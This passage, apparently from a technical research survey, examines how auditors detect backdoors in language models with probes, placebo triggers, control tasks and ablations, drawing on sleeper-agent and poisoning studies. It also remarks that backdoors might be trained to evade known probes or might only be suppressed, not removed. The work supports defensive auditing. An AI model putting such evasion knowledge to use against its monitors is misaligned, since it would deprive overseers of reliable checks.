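The researchers then tried the same procedure on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, and it did not separate the years. In the sleeper agent, questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes, but plain factual questions reached up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, yet the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. That figure overstates how well random directions work, because picking the best one requires labeled examples of the trigger. Still, a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it can separate two groups this well only if they differ greatly. The yes/no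 questions therefore succeeded largely because the distinction was so prominent in this model, and less because of any special connection between helpfulness and defection.

How well the 2023 and 2024 prompts separated also depended on the type of question. The researchers computed the ratio of between-class to within-class variance for the two years at each layer. For coding questions, which set off the backdoor in 2024, the ratio was low in early layers, high in the middle and lower again in late layers. For other questions, which never set it off, the ratio stayed low throughout. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction in which activations on coding questions varied most corresponded to the trigger, and other questions hardly separated by year along that direction. If the model had represented only the year, both kinds of question should have separated. The researchers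 concluded that it represented whether it would defect.

The result on Claude 2 does not prove that clean models don't encode triggers. The researchers fitted the probe's direction on yes/no answers to generic questions, and there was no reason to expect Claude 2 to represent the year along that direction. A probe trained on prompts labeled "2023" and "2024" could have found a different direction and would very likely have told the two years apart.

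The generic probe is useful to an auditor because it scores near chance on a clean model, so a higher score would be easy to see. Comparing its scores on coding and other questions helps in a similar way, because a model that only recognizes the year is less likely to produce a difference between them. However, the backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents still worked, so these results do not show how the probe would score on a model whose backdoor had been suppressed or severed.

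Later work supports the finding for planted backdoors but casts doubt on how far it extends. Reese and colleagues trained their probes on labeled triggers, which is an easier task, and the best layer reached an average AUROC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the payload came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later, so the way an attacker plants a backdoor affects how well a probe can detect it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt the defection probe as a baseline and tested it on 100 triggered prompts per backdoor and the same 100 with the trigger removed. This pairing rules out differences in the rest of the prompt as an explanation for the result, which a comparison with a clean model cannot do, but it doesn't show how the probe would score on a clean model.

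*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the probes may work so well because the sleeper agents are too simple. Anthropic's researchers raised a similar concern, that the prominent signal might result from how they inserted the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that an attacker could train a backdoor against a known probe, and that other model families might not have the same signature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) groups the defection probes with methods for decoding activations, separately from interventions that control behavior. That seems right, because the researchers only read the direction and did not change it to see whether the insecure code disappeared.

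### Clean controls in two recent detectors

In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors in GUI agents, models that take a screenshot and an instruction and decide what to do on the screen. They backdoored a 3-billion-parameter model with five types of visual trigger, such as an icon in the corner or a banner. A simple detector measures how far the agent's last-layer activation is from its average on clean screens. Unusual clean screens also produce activations far from that average, so distance alone doesn't distinguish them from screens with triggers.

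The audit also measures how much changing the instruction and blurring part of the screen each shift the activation. It compares these shifts with those for clean screens that are equally far from the average, and flags a screen if one region affects the activation unusually strongly or the instruction affects it unusually weakly. Among screens that the distance test had already marked as unusual, the audit flagged 91% to 100% of the triggered ones, depending on the trigger, and 12.5% to 16.5% of the clean ones. It improved most on distance alone when the trigger was an icon that appeared in random places, raising the AUROC for separating triggered from clean screens from 0.791 to 0.987.

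Kou and colleagues also showed three of the triggers to an agent that had no backdoor. The audit raised an alarm on 0.8% to 1.2% of these screens, close to the 0.6% on the same agent's ordinary screens. In another control, they showed backdoored agents triggers meant for different backdoors. One of these triggers, an overlay, contained the icon that the agent's own backdoor responded to. The agent clicked inside the overlay on 89.9% of the screens, and the audit raised an alarm on 89.6%. The audit's alarms therefore depend on how the trigger affects the agent, and a strange icon alone does not set them off.

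The controls have limits. The researchers did not test the corner icon and the banner on the clean agent. They also tried six harmless changes to the screens, but none made the screens score as more unusual on the distance test. They acknowledge that an input that moves the activation as a trigger does would raise an alarm whether or not the agent has a backdoor. As with Claude 2, the low alarm rate on the clean agent applies only to one score. A probe trained to tell screens with the icon from screens without it would probably succeed on that agent, because the icon is visible on the screen.

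Khilar's weight-based detector shows how a mismatch between the suspect and its clean comparisons can produce false alarms. It scores each token k as

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where σ(k) is the strength with which the suspect's weight changes act on the token, and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the same quantity over pairs of clean fine-tunes. The correction made a large difference. On three backdoors that Khilar scored both ways, the corrected score found the trigger every time and the raw σ(k) never did.

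Khilar tested whether a model had a backdoor by comparing its highest z with the highest value among held-out clean models. Two of six clean models exceeded this threshold, by 5% and 6%. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so their weight changes differed in size from those of the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to the typical size for a clean fine-tune, the detector flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in the test. With only six clean models, zero false alarms is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. But the cause of the original errors was clear, and it applies to probes too. If the clean twins trained at a different learning rate or for fewer steps than the suspect, the suspect's probe result can exceed theirs for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

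Even a well-controlled excess over the clean-model baseline may indicate only that the model was once poisoned. One of Khilar's poisoned models lost its backdoor entirely after its early layers were trained further on clean data, but the detector still ranked a trigger token first in the whole vocabulary.

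## What can control tasks and placebo triggers rule out?

Besides running the same probe on clean twins, the auditor can retrain the probe on the cleaned model with labels or strings that have nothing to do with the backdoor. If the probe does equally well on those, its success with the trigger is no reason to suspect that the backdoor survived.

### Selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) developed control tasks for probes that test for grammar. These probes could predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations with high accuracy. But a flexible enough probe might do this by recognizing each word and remembering its usual part of speech, even if the activations held no grammatical information.

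Their control task measures how accurate a probe can be that way. It assigns each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags are drawn from the same 45 with roughly the same frequencies. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as an adverb. The assignments follow no grammatical rule, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

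Hewitt and Liang trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones, so most of its extra capacity went into memorizing. Shrinking the layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

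The control also changed which layer looked better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but it was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the word embeddings. An auditor who compares layers has the same problem, since a probe may detect a trigger best in an early layer only because words are easiest to identify there.

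Control tasks don't carry over fully from part-of-speech tagging to trigger detection. In tagging, the control is meant to expose a probe that relies on word identity, but a trigger probe has to rely on it, because the trigger consists of certain words. A trigger probe can therefore have low selectivity even in a model whose backdoor works perfectly.

### How much a linear probe can memorize

Auditors usually choose linear probes because they are simple, but in a high-dimensional space even a linear probe can memorize a lot. To fit n prompts exactly, it needs a weight vector w and a constant b such that

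w·h_i + b = y_i  for i = 1, …, n,

where h_i is the activation vector for prompt i and y_i is +1 or −1. With d-dimensional activations there are d + 1 unknowns. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the others, the equations have a solution for every possible choice of labels.

The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so an auditor who fits a probe to 200 prompts can expect 100% accuracy on those prompts, whether she labels them by trigger or at random. Even with 8,194 points in general position, a random labeling is linearly separable half the time. Only held-out prompts can show whether the probe has learned a pattern or memorized its training labels. She needs enough of them, because on 40 balanced prompts, a probe that has learned nothing still gets at least 65% right about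 4% of the time.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how often probes memorize their training examples. Nadaf trained small neural networks as probes to predict a model's correct answers from its activations. Of these probes, 591 ranked the correct answer among their top ten words on at least 95% of training examples, but 426 of those 591 did so on fewer than 10% of held-out examples.

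Nadaf phrased every question in eight ways and kept all eight together in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a question from training. For the same reason, the auditor should keep the triggered and untriggered versions of a passage together.

### Four controls for a trigger

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels. The auditor gives the passages random labels, with near-duplicates sharing a label, and trains the probe as before. Held-out accuracy should be close to 50%. If it is clearly higher, copies of the same text have probably leaked from the training set into the test set, and she should not trust her original score either.

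She can come closer to Hewitt and Liang's design by assigning random labels to rare strings. She might collect 40 phrases of three rare foreign words, insert each into 50 passages, and label a random half of the phrases "positive". The probe then classifies new passages containing the same phrases. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) similarly assign random labels to pairs or triples of tokens when a property depends on several tokens. If the probe learns the arbitrary grouping almost perfectly, strings of this kind are easy to detect in general. But learning 40 phrases is harder than learning one, so subtracting this score from the trigger's score makes the trigger look more unusual than it is.

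Placebo triggers avoid that mismatch. A placebo is a string that resembles the trigger in rarity, length and position but that nobody ever paired with the payload. For "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", the auditor would choose three equally rare words from other languages that the tokenizer splits into about as many pieces. She then trains one probe per placebo to detect its presence, exactly as she did for the trigger, and checks where the trigger ranks. With m placebos, k of which score at least as high as the trigger, the p-value is

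p = (1 + k) / (1 + m).

If probes detect 2 of 99 placebos at least as well as the trigger, the p-value is 0.03. With 19 placebos, it can't go below 0.05. The p-value assumes that the trigger would be like any of the placebos if no one had trained the model on it, so its reliability depends on how closely the placebos match the trigger.

An auditor can use partial and reordered triggers to test which part of the phrase the probe responds to. In the probe's training data, the word "Sisu" may appear only in triggered prompts, in which case the probe can work by detecting that word alone. The auditor can apply the probe to "Sisu" alone, to "Jugaad Utepils", and to the five other orders of the three words. If the scores hardly change, the probe detects individual words, and she can retrain it with these variants as negative examples. Reese and colleagues did a simpler version of this when they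 compared triggers with ordinary texts that ended in the same word.

| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe memorized prompts, or test data leaked into training | Whether other strings are just as readable |
| Random labels on rare strings | The probe can't learn arbitrary strings this well | Whether the trigger differs from any one of them |
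| Placebo triggers | Any similar string would score as high | Whether the difference comes from the phrase itself, from exposure in training, or from a backdoor |
| Partial and reordered triggers | The probe responds to a single word | Whether a clean model also represents the whole phrase |

A control rules something out only if it scores clearly lower than the real trigger. Even then, high selectivity shows only that the activations carry the label in a form the probe can learn. The real trigger could score higher than all 99 placebos in a model where it no longer sets off the backdoor behavior, because poisoned training can leave behind a stronger representation of the trigger. Wang and colleagues, who use selectivity throughout, also note that a model does not necessarily use what a probe can decode.

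### A control that changed the verdict

Nadaf mainly studied function vectors, which are directions computed from worked examples of a task. Adding one to a model's activations makes the model do the task. Nadaf used probes to find out whether the answers were already readable in six models without the added direction. In one task, the model had to name the color of an object.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the color probe had the correct answer among its ten best guesses 82.4% of the time. Nadaf trained a control probe with the colors randomly reassigned among the objects, and it reached 88.2%. The control beat the real probe on the other five models too, so Nadaf rejected six results that would otherwise have counted as successes. The task had only about eight different colors, so a probe that ignored the object and listed common colors would nearly always include the right one.

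On some other tasks, the control scored far below the real probe. When the models had to name the category something belongs to, the real probe on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 reached 93.4% and the control 19.9%. To score that high, the real probe had to use information about the particular word.

The color result is too weak to establish Nadaf's conclusion that the probes could recover nothing specific to the object. With a fifth of the 85 objects held out, the gap on Llama amounts to one object in 17. With only about eight colors, a top-ten score can hardly distinguish a probe that recovers an object's color from one that has no information about it. Applying Gemma 2's output layer to its intermediate activations put the right color in the top ten 72.9% of the time, so at least some color information was present. The control showed that the probe scores were worthless as evidence,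 but not that the information was missing.

Unbalanced data can also mislead an auditor. If 95% of her prompts lack the trigger, a probe that always predicts "no trigger" has 95% accuracy. A control with shuffled labels would expose the problem by scoring about the same. Reporting the AUROC would also expose it.

### Control scores also depend on the model

Hewitt and Liang intended control accuracy to measure what the probe can learn by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (*Probing via Prompting*, 2022) tested this by running the random-tag task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should have been the same on both models. On the copy with random weights, it fell from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a network with hidden layers.

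Control-task accuracy fell furthest for the paper's own method, from 74.5% with pretrained weights to 7.7% with random weights. This method trains a prefix that gets the model itself to output the tag. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the pretrained GPT-2. Yet with random weights it scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, so it seemed to learn the least by itself. The pretrained model's activations evidently made even arbitrary labels easier to learn.

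This complicates comparisons between a cleaned model and its clean twin. The natural measure combines both kinds of control:

(trigger − placebo in the cleaned model) − (trigger − placebo in the twin).

Suppose the trigger's AUROC is 0.95 in both models, while the placebos average 0.80 in the cleaned model and 0.90 in the twin. The formula gives 0.10, but this difference comes entirely from the placebos, since the trigger is equally readable in both models. The auditor should report all four scores so that readers can see where a difference arises.

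Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different kind of control in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They keep the real labels and remove information from the representation. If T is the label, R the representation and c a function applied to it, then

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about the other. Processing can only lose information. In their main case, c replaces each word's vector in context with its fixed embedding, so the difference between the two sides is what context adds.

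If c keeps the embeddings of the whole prompt, the gain is zero whether the model is clean, cleaned or backdoored. The words determine whether the trigger is present, so the layer and the embeddings both contain all the information about the label. An auditor may still measure a nonzero gain, because she has to estimate it from the losses of two trained probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) derives the error in this estimate, which is the difference between how far each probe is from the true label probabilities. If the probe on the embeddings trained badly, the layer would seem to add information that was already in the text.

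### Measuring how hard the probe had to work

For a conspicuous trigger, probe accuracy may reach 100% on the trigger and all the placebos, so the difference between them is zero. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which is smaller when strong regularities in the activations predict the labels.

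Their online version needs only an ordinary probe. The sender transmits a first small block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1 | activations of block i + 1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K the number of possible labels, and p_i the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the labels. With two labels, an uninformed guess costs one bit. A correct prediction with 99% confidence costs 0.014 bits, and a wrong one with the same confidence costs 6.6. A probe that learns from few examples therefore gives a much shorter message than one that gets there slowly, even if both end up at 100%.

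Voita and Titov's part-of-speech probe on the first layer of ELMo had 97.5% accuracy on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones. The online code was 96 kilobits long for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. On the embeddings below that layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags, 96.3% against 93.7%, so the selectivity was negative. The code was still much shorter for the real tags, 173 kilobits against 302. A second method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to transmit the probe's weights, gave similar results.

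If the activations were useless, encoding the auditor's labels for 1,000 balanced prompts would take 1,000 bits. Suppose the trigger's labels took 40 bits and each placebo's took between 150 and 200. The trigger would then be unusually easy to learn, even though every probe eventually classified the prompts perfectly. The cause could still be the model's exposure to the phrase during poisoning or cleaning.

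### What a layer adds to the words

Description length compares one string with another. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and others introduced in *Conditional probing* (2021), compares a layer with information that the auditor already has. Call that baseline B, the layer's activations φ(X) and the label Y. The method trains one probe on B, with zeros in place of the layer, and another on B and the layer together. What the layer adds is

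I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)),

where H_V is the uncertainty that remains after the best prediction by a probe from the family V, such as all linear probes.

A simpler method trains one probe on the layer and one on the baseline and subtracts their scores, but this can miss information that the layer adds to the baseline. Suppose the label has one bit of uncertainty, each probe alone removes half a bit, and a probe with both inputs removes 0.9 bits. Subtracting the two separate scores gives zero, while conditional probing compares the probe with both inputs to the baseline probe and finds that the layer adds 0.4 bits.

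Restricting the probes to one family also weakens the conclusion from mutual information. If the auditor only wants to know whether the phrase is present, a list of the words in the prompt is nearly enough, and the layer adds almost nothing. If the negative examples contain the same three words in other orders, the list doesn't help, because it is the same for every order. A layer that helps must then have combined the words with their order. That property is more interesting than word identity, but a clean model has it too, since word order matters in ordinary text.

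In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of probing by predicting the activations from features such as word meanings and grammatical categories. They then remove one feature and measure how much worse the prediction gets. An auditor could use the individual words and a marker for the complete trigger as features, then test whether the marker explains anything the words don't. Shen and colleagues note that their method is observational and can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

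### When placebos mislead

A placebo trigger is useful only if it has no connection to the backdoor, which is hard to guarantee. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made two chat models answer harmful requests, then tested ten alternatives to each trigger on 50 requests. In Llama 2 7B, the original trigger "BadMagic" succeeded 70% of the time, "agic" 52% and "Magic" 36%. For another backdoor, "OpenAI" alone succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 66% for the full trigger "Discussing OpenAI". They concluded that more than one trigger can activate a backdoor.

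However, all the alternatives were fragments of the real triggers, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated words work. The comparison also doesn't include requests without a trigger. For each of the three backdoors in Llama 2, even the weakest fragment succeeded 30% to 36% of the time, so perhaps about a third of the requests would have succeeded without any trigger.

A placebo that shares tokens with the trigger may itself be a partial trigger. An auditor who has the model from before the cleaning can check that her placebos don't produce the payload more often than ordinary prompts do. Cleaning can also change how the model processes placebos. Bouger and colleagues consider it possible that the model learned to ignore any run of three rare words, which would affect the trigger and its placebos alike.

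A backdoor may also change how a model responds to words unrelated to the trigger. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations that train a shared model by exchanging adapters, small sets of weights added to a common base. One participant poisons its adapter so that the model refuses any request containing "BadMagic". The other participants don't know this word. To test an adapter, they write a prompt with two ordinary examples and a third in which a request containing an arbitrary word gets a refusal. They then make a new request with the same word and count how often the model copies the refusal.

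With the word "Placid", the backdoored adapter refused 86.7% of the time and a clean one 6.7%. When Biswas and colleagues used "the" as a control, the backdoored adapter still refused 60.0% of the time, against 6.7% for the clean one. When the data varied more between participants, the figures for "the" were 30.0% and 0.0%. Each score comes from 30 prompts and a single training run, but the first result for "the", 18 refusals against 2, is a large difference. The poisoning apparently made the adapter more likely to imitate refusals in general.

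This was a behavioral test of a live backdoor, so a probe on a cleaned model might behave differently. But it shows that subtracting a placebo's score can hide evidence of a backdoor. In the backdoored adapter, the scores for "Placid" and "the" differ by only 26.7 points, while the two adapters' scores for "Placid" differ by 80. If a backdoor changes a model's response to many words, the trigger and its placebos will look alike inside that model, and only a comparison with a clean model will reveal the change.

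## Why does readable information not have to drive behavior?

Suppose the trigger scores far above every placebo and far above its own score in every clean twin. The auditor would then know that the cleaned model represents the phrase unusually strongly, but not whether the model uses that representation. She trained the probe on activations from one layer, without involving the layers after it. If she gave the later layers random weights, the model would output nonsense, but the activations at the probed layer and the probe's score would stay the same.

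A successful probe shows only a statistical relation between the model's activations and the presence of the trigger. The model uses the trigger information only if changing that information in an activation changes the output that later layers compute from it.

### Three models with the same probe score

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Let t be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Let g be a suppressor, a feature that cleaning added and that copies t. The payload's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where the payload logit z is

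- −4 + 8t in the live model,
- −4 in the severed model,
- −4 + 8t − 8g in the suppressed model.

All three models store t in their activations, so a probe reads it perfectly in each. Without the trigger, every logit is −4 and the payload has a probability of about 2%. With the trigger, the live model's logit rises to 4, which gives 98%. The severed model stays at −4. So does the suppressed model, because −4 + 8 − 8 = −4. The two cleaned models have the same probe score and the same ASR, and only an intervention tells them apart:

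| Intervention on triggered prompts | Live | Severed | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| Remove g | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Remove t before the model computes g | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Remove t after the model computes g | 2% | 2% | 0.0006% |

Removing g brings the payload back only in the suppressed model. Removing t before the model computes g leaves the logit unchanged in both cleaned models, since in the suppressed one g disappears along with t. An auditor who saw no effect from this ablation might wrongly conclude that the suppressed model had lost its path to the payload. If she removed t later, when g was already 1, that model's logit would fall from −4 to −12, so the result depends on where in the network she removes t. In a real model, she would also have to find the suppressor first, and it may be spread over many features and cancel the path only partly.

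### Information that the task does not need

A model can represent a property that its training gave it no reason to represent. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one version of each encoder only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. For comparison, they trained another version on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both versions for the tense of new sentences.

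The probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training when the encoder averaged the states of a recurrent network. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers repeated this with four encoders and two other properties, whether the subject and the object were singular or plural, and the largest drop was 2.6 percentage points. The probe's training and test sentences used different target words, so memorized words don't explain the scores.

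Much of the information came from the encoders' word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Similarly, the auditor's Llama could represent the trigger phrase before anyone poisoned or cleaned it. These encoders are much simpler than a transformer, though, and the comparison shows only that the task did not require tense. To find out whether an encoder ignored tense, the researchers would have had to change the tense information and see whether its answers changed.

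Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this kind of test on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the probe's direction w from each activation h:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

Other directions may still carry the property, so they trained a new probe on the edited activations, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with many possible labels, they removed several directions each time. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's output layer and counted how often it predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

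| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | Random directions removed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT evidently needed parts of speech, but it did not need phrase boundaries, although a probe detected them far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing a property, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation. They also conclude that BERT needs grammatical relations between words, but that result is weak because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions,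 and removing 738 random ones did nearly as much damage. BERT predicted 7.1% of words correctly after the targeted removal and 12.3% after the random one.

The finding on phrase boundaries holds only for the output and the layer that the researchers tested. BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing the starts of phrases lowered it to 56.9%, and removing the ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly larger drops than removing random directions caused. Boundaries may help a little when the model has to guess. The researchers also suggest that earlier layers may have already used them. Similarly, an auditor who finds that removing the trigger at layer 16 has no effect on French output has not shown that the model never uses the trigger.

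Information can also reach the output without changing the model's answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a small example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. A layer stores a label Z, which is 0 or 1, and the model's scores for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever Z = 1. A probe on the layer recovers the correct label in all of those cases. But the second score is −2 or −1 depending on Z, so the label can also be read from the scores, which means later layers did not discard it.

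A trigger can also still affect the output when the ASR is zero. For example, if the trigger raised the payload logit from −12 to −8 (invented numbers), the payload's probability would increase more than fiftyfold, but only to 0.03%. The auditor would probably see no French in 1,000 attempts.

### A label that only accompanies the cause

Even when removing a property changes the output, the model may have been using something correlated with that property instead. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the removed labels back as an extra input and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had also destroyed other information.

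A probe can also succeed on a label that is only correlated with what the backdoor responds to. In the auditor's prompts, three rare foreign words appear in a row only as the phrase "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". If the backdoor responded to any three such words, a probe trained to detect the phrase would still score perfectly. Removing only the information specific to that phrase might then leave the French output unchanged.

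Ravulapalli and Chadha found probes that picked up such a stand-in. In their task, a text first states what some boxes contain and then changes the contents. Probes recovered the original contents 54% to 87% of the time but the current contents at most 29% of the time. If the contents had never changed, the labels for original and current contents would have been identical, and the same probes would have seemed to show that the models kept track of the boxes.

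### The probe's direction and the model's direction

A model may use the trigger information but read it along a different direction from the one the probe finds. In an invented model, the first coordinate of the activation is t + n and the second is n, where t is the trigger signal and n is variation unrelated to the trigger. Later layers read only the first coordinate. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels n and leaves t. Half of the probe's weight is therefore on the second coordinate, which contains no trigger information and which later layers ignore. If the auditor removes the probe's direction, the first coordinate becomes n + t/2, so later layers still receive half of the trigger signal.

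Probes of similar accuracy can also have very different weights. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic-regression probes on an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with several penalties on large weights. Every probe had a training accuracy between 98% and 100%. But probes trained with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of their 30 largest-weight SAE features with probes trained without a penalty.

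For their main experiment, they therefore used a probe with no such setting. They asked the model whether factual statements were true, with an instruction to answer deceptively. The probe's direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. An SAE split the activations into 16,384 features, which the researchers ranked in two ways, by how closely each feature aligned with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. The researchers then removed different sets from the activations and counted how often the answer changed between "True" and "False":

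| Removed from the activations | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, counting how active they were | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed half as many answers as removing the 16 that were high on both lists, although it shifted the probe's score more than three times as far. The probe-aligned features also made up a larger part of the activation (13.9% of its length against 5.7%), so the size of the edit doesn't explain the difference. The random features are a weaker control because most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing 16 random ones changes almost nothing.

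The paper's title overstates these results. Removing the probe's direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, so the model uses something along that direction, at least in this one model, layer and task. But choosing causes by the size of the probe's weights alone failed.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether the directions found by probes affect a model's answers, using six sizes of Pythia, an open model family with checkpoints saved throughout training. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes for a target variable in four kinds of short task had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size. Xun then steered the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations, and compared the effect on the answer's score with the effect of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. Four of the other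 five moved the answer the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one moved it the right way. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions.

Xun describes this as information becoming readable before it becomes causal. But the readable directions still had no lasting effect on the model's behavior at the end of training, so the "before" is a guess about what would happen with more training or a different intervention. A replication on two models from another family showed a similar but weaker pattern.

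The edits may also have been too small. Xun's edits had a standard length of 1. Other lengths made no difference, according to the paper, but Ravulapalli and Chadha obtained large effects with a vector half as long as the activation. Their prompts listed six pairs of items, followed by filler text and a question about one pair. After 8,000 training steps, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia answered 298 of these questions wrongly. The researchers used the probe's weights to build a direction from the model's answer to another answer. Steering toward the correct answer fixed 239 of the errors, steering toward the probe's prediction fixed 56, and steering in a random direction of the same length fixed 12. The first two edits were identical when the probe's prediction was correct, so the gap between 239 and 56 comes entirely from questions where the prediction was wrong.

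At step 1,000 of training, the probe direction for the correct answer repaired only 9 of 324 errors, compared with 5 for a random direction. By the end of training, 271 errors remained. The direction for the correct answer repaired 241 of them, and the direction for the probe's guess repaired 174. A direction from a probe can therefore have little or no effect at one stage of training and a strong effect later.

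These repairs do not show that the unedited model uses the same direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that when steering any model, a large push may change the output through a path that ordinary prompts never activate. This is a serious problem for the auditor, because a strong enough push toward French would probably make the originally released Llama write French too.

### When a probe misses information that matters

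The reverse also happens. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images until it made no mistakes. The model has a vector, or token, for each patch of the image, and a summary token from which the output layer computes the count. They trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. They also copied activations from the model's run on one image into the same layer and position of its run on another (activation patching) and checked whether the model's count changed.

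In one test, researchers used two images, the first containing shapes A and B and the second only A. They copied the token at A's position from the first image to the second. Both images had the same shape there, so a token that encoded only its own patch would have changed nothing. But copying it in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2. The token must have carried information about the rest of the image, although probes recovered little about the count from such tokens at that depth.

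In the final layers, by contrast, probes on the shapes' tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying those tokens no longer affected the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the summary token already held a count by then and no longer took in information from the others. If so, the probes were reading information left over from a count the model had already made. A probe on the late layers of a model with a working backdoor might similarly detect French output that earlier layers had already determined. Probes also read the count from the summary token with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers, perhaps because other tokens were still overwriting it before then.

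The patching covered only 20 pairs of artificial images. The probes also had a harder task than the patching test, since they had to identify the exact count from 1 to 10. If a token encoded only that there was more than one shape, a probe could fail to read the count from it, but patching that token could still change the answer from 1 to 2. In images with three or four shapes, patching often moved the answer in the right direction without reaching the full count, which fits this explanation.

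An auditor could make the same mistake by probing for something more specific than the backdoor needs, or at a single position when the signal is spread over several. Elazar and colleagues write that a model cannot use information for which a probe does no better than chance. This claim is too strong because a linear probe at one position covers only a small part of what later layers can read. For example, the language probes missed the working backdoor in Gaperon-8B.

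In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for signs that a language model represents the paths it does not choose in a symbolic environment. The probe was 52.1% accurate, where chance was 50%, even though the method had passed its positive controls. Sion concluded only that this probe had not detected such representations under these conditions. If the auditor's probe fell to chance after cleaning, she should likewise treat that as weak evidence that the backdoor was gone.

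### What probes are still good for

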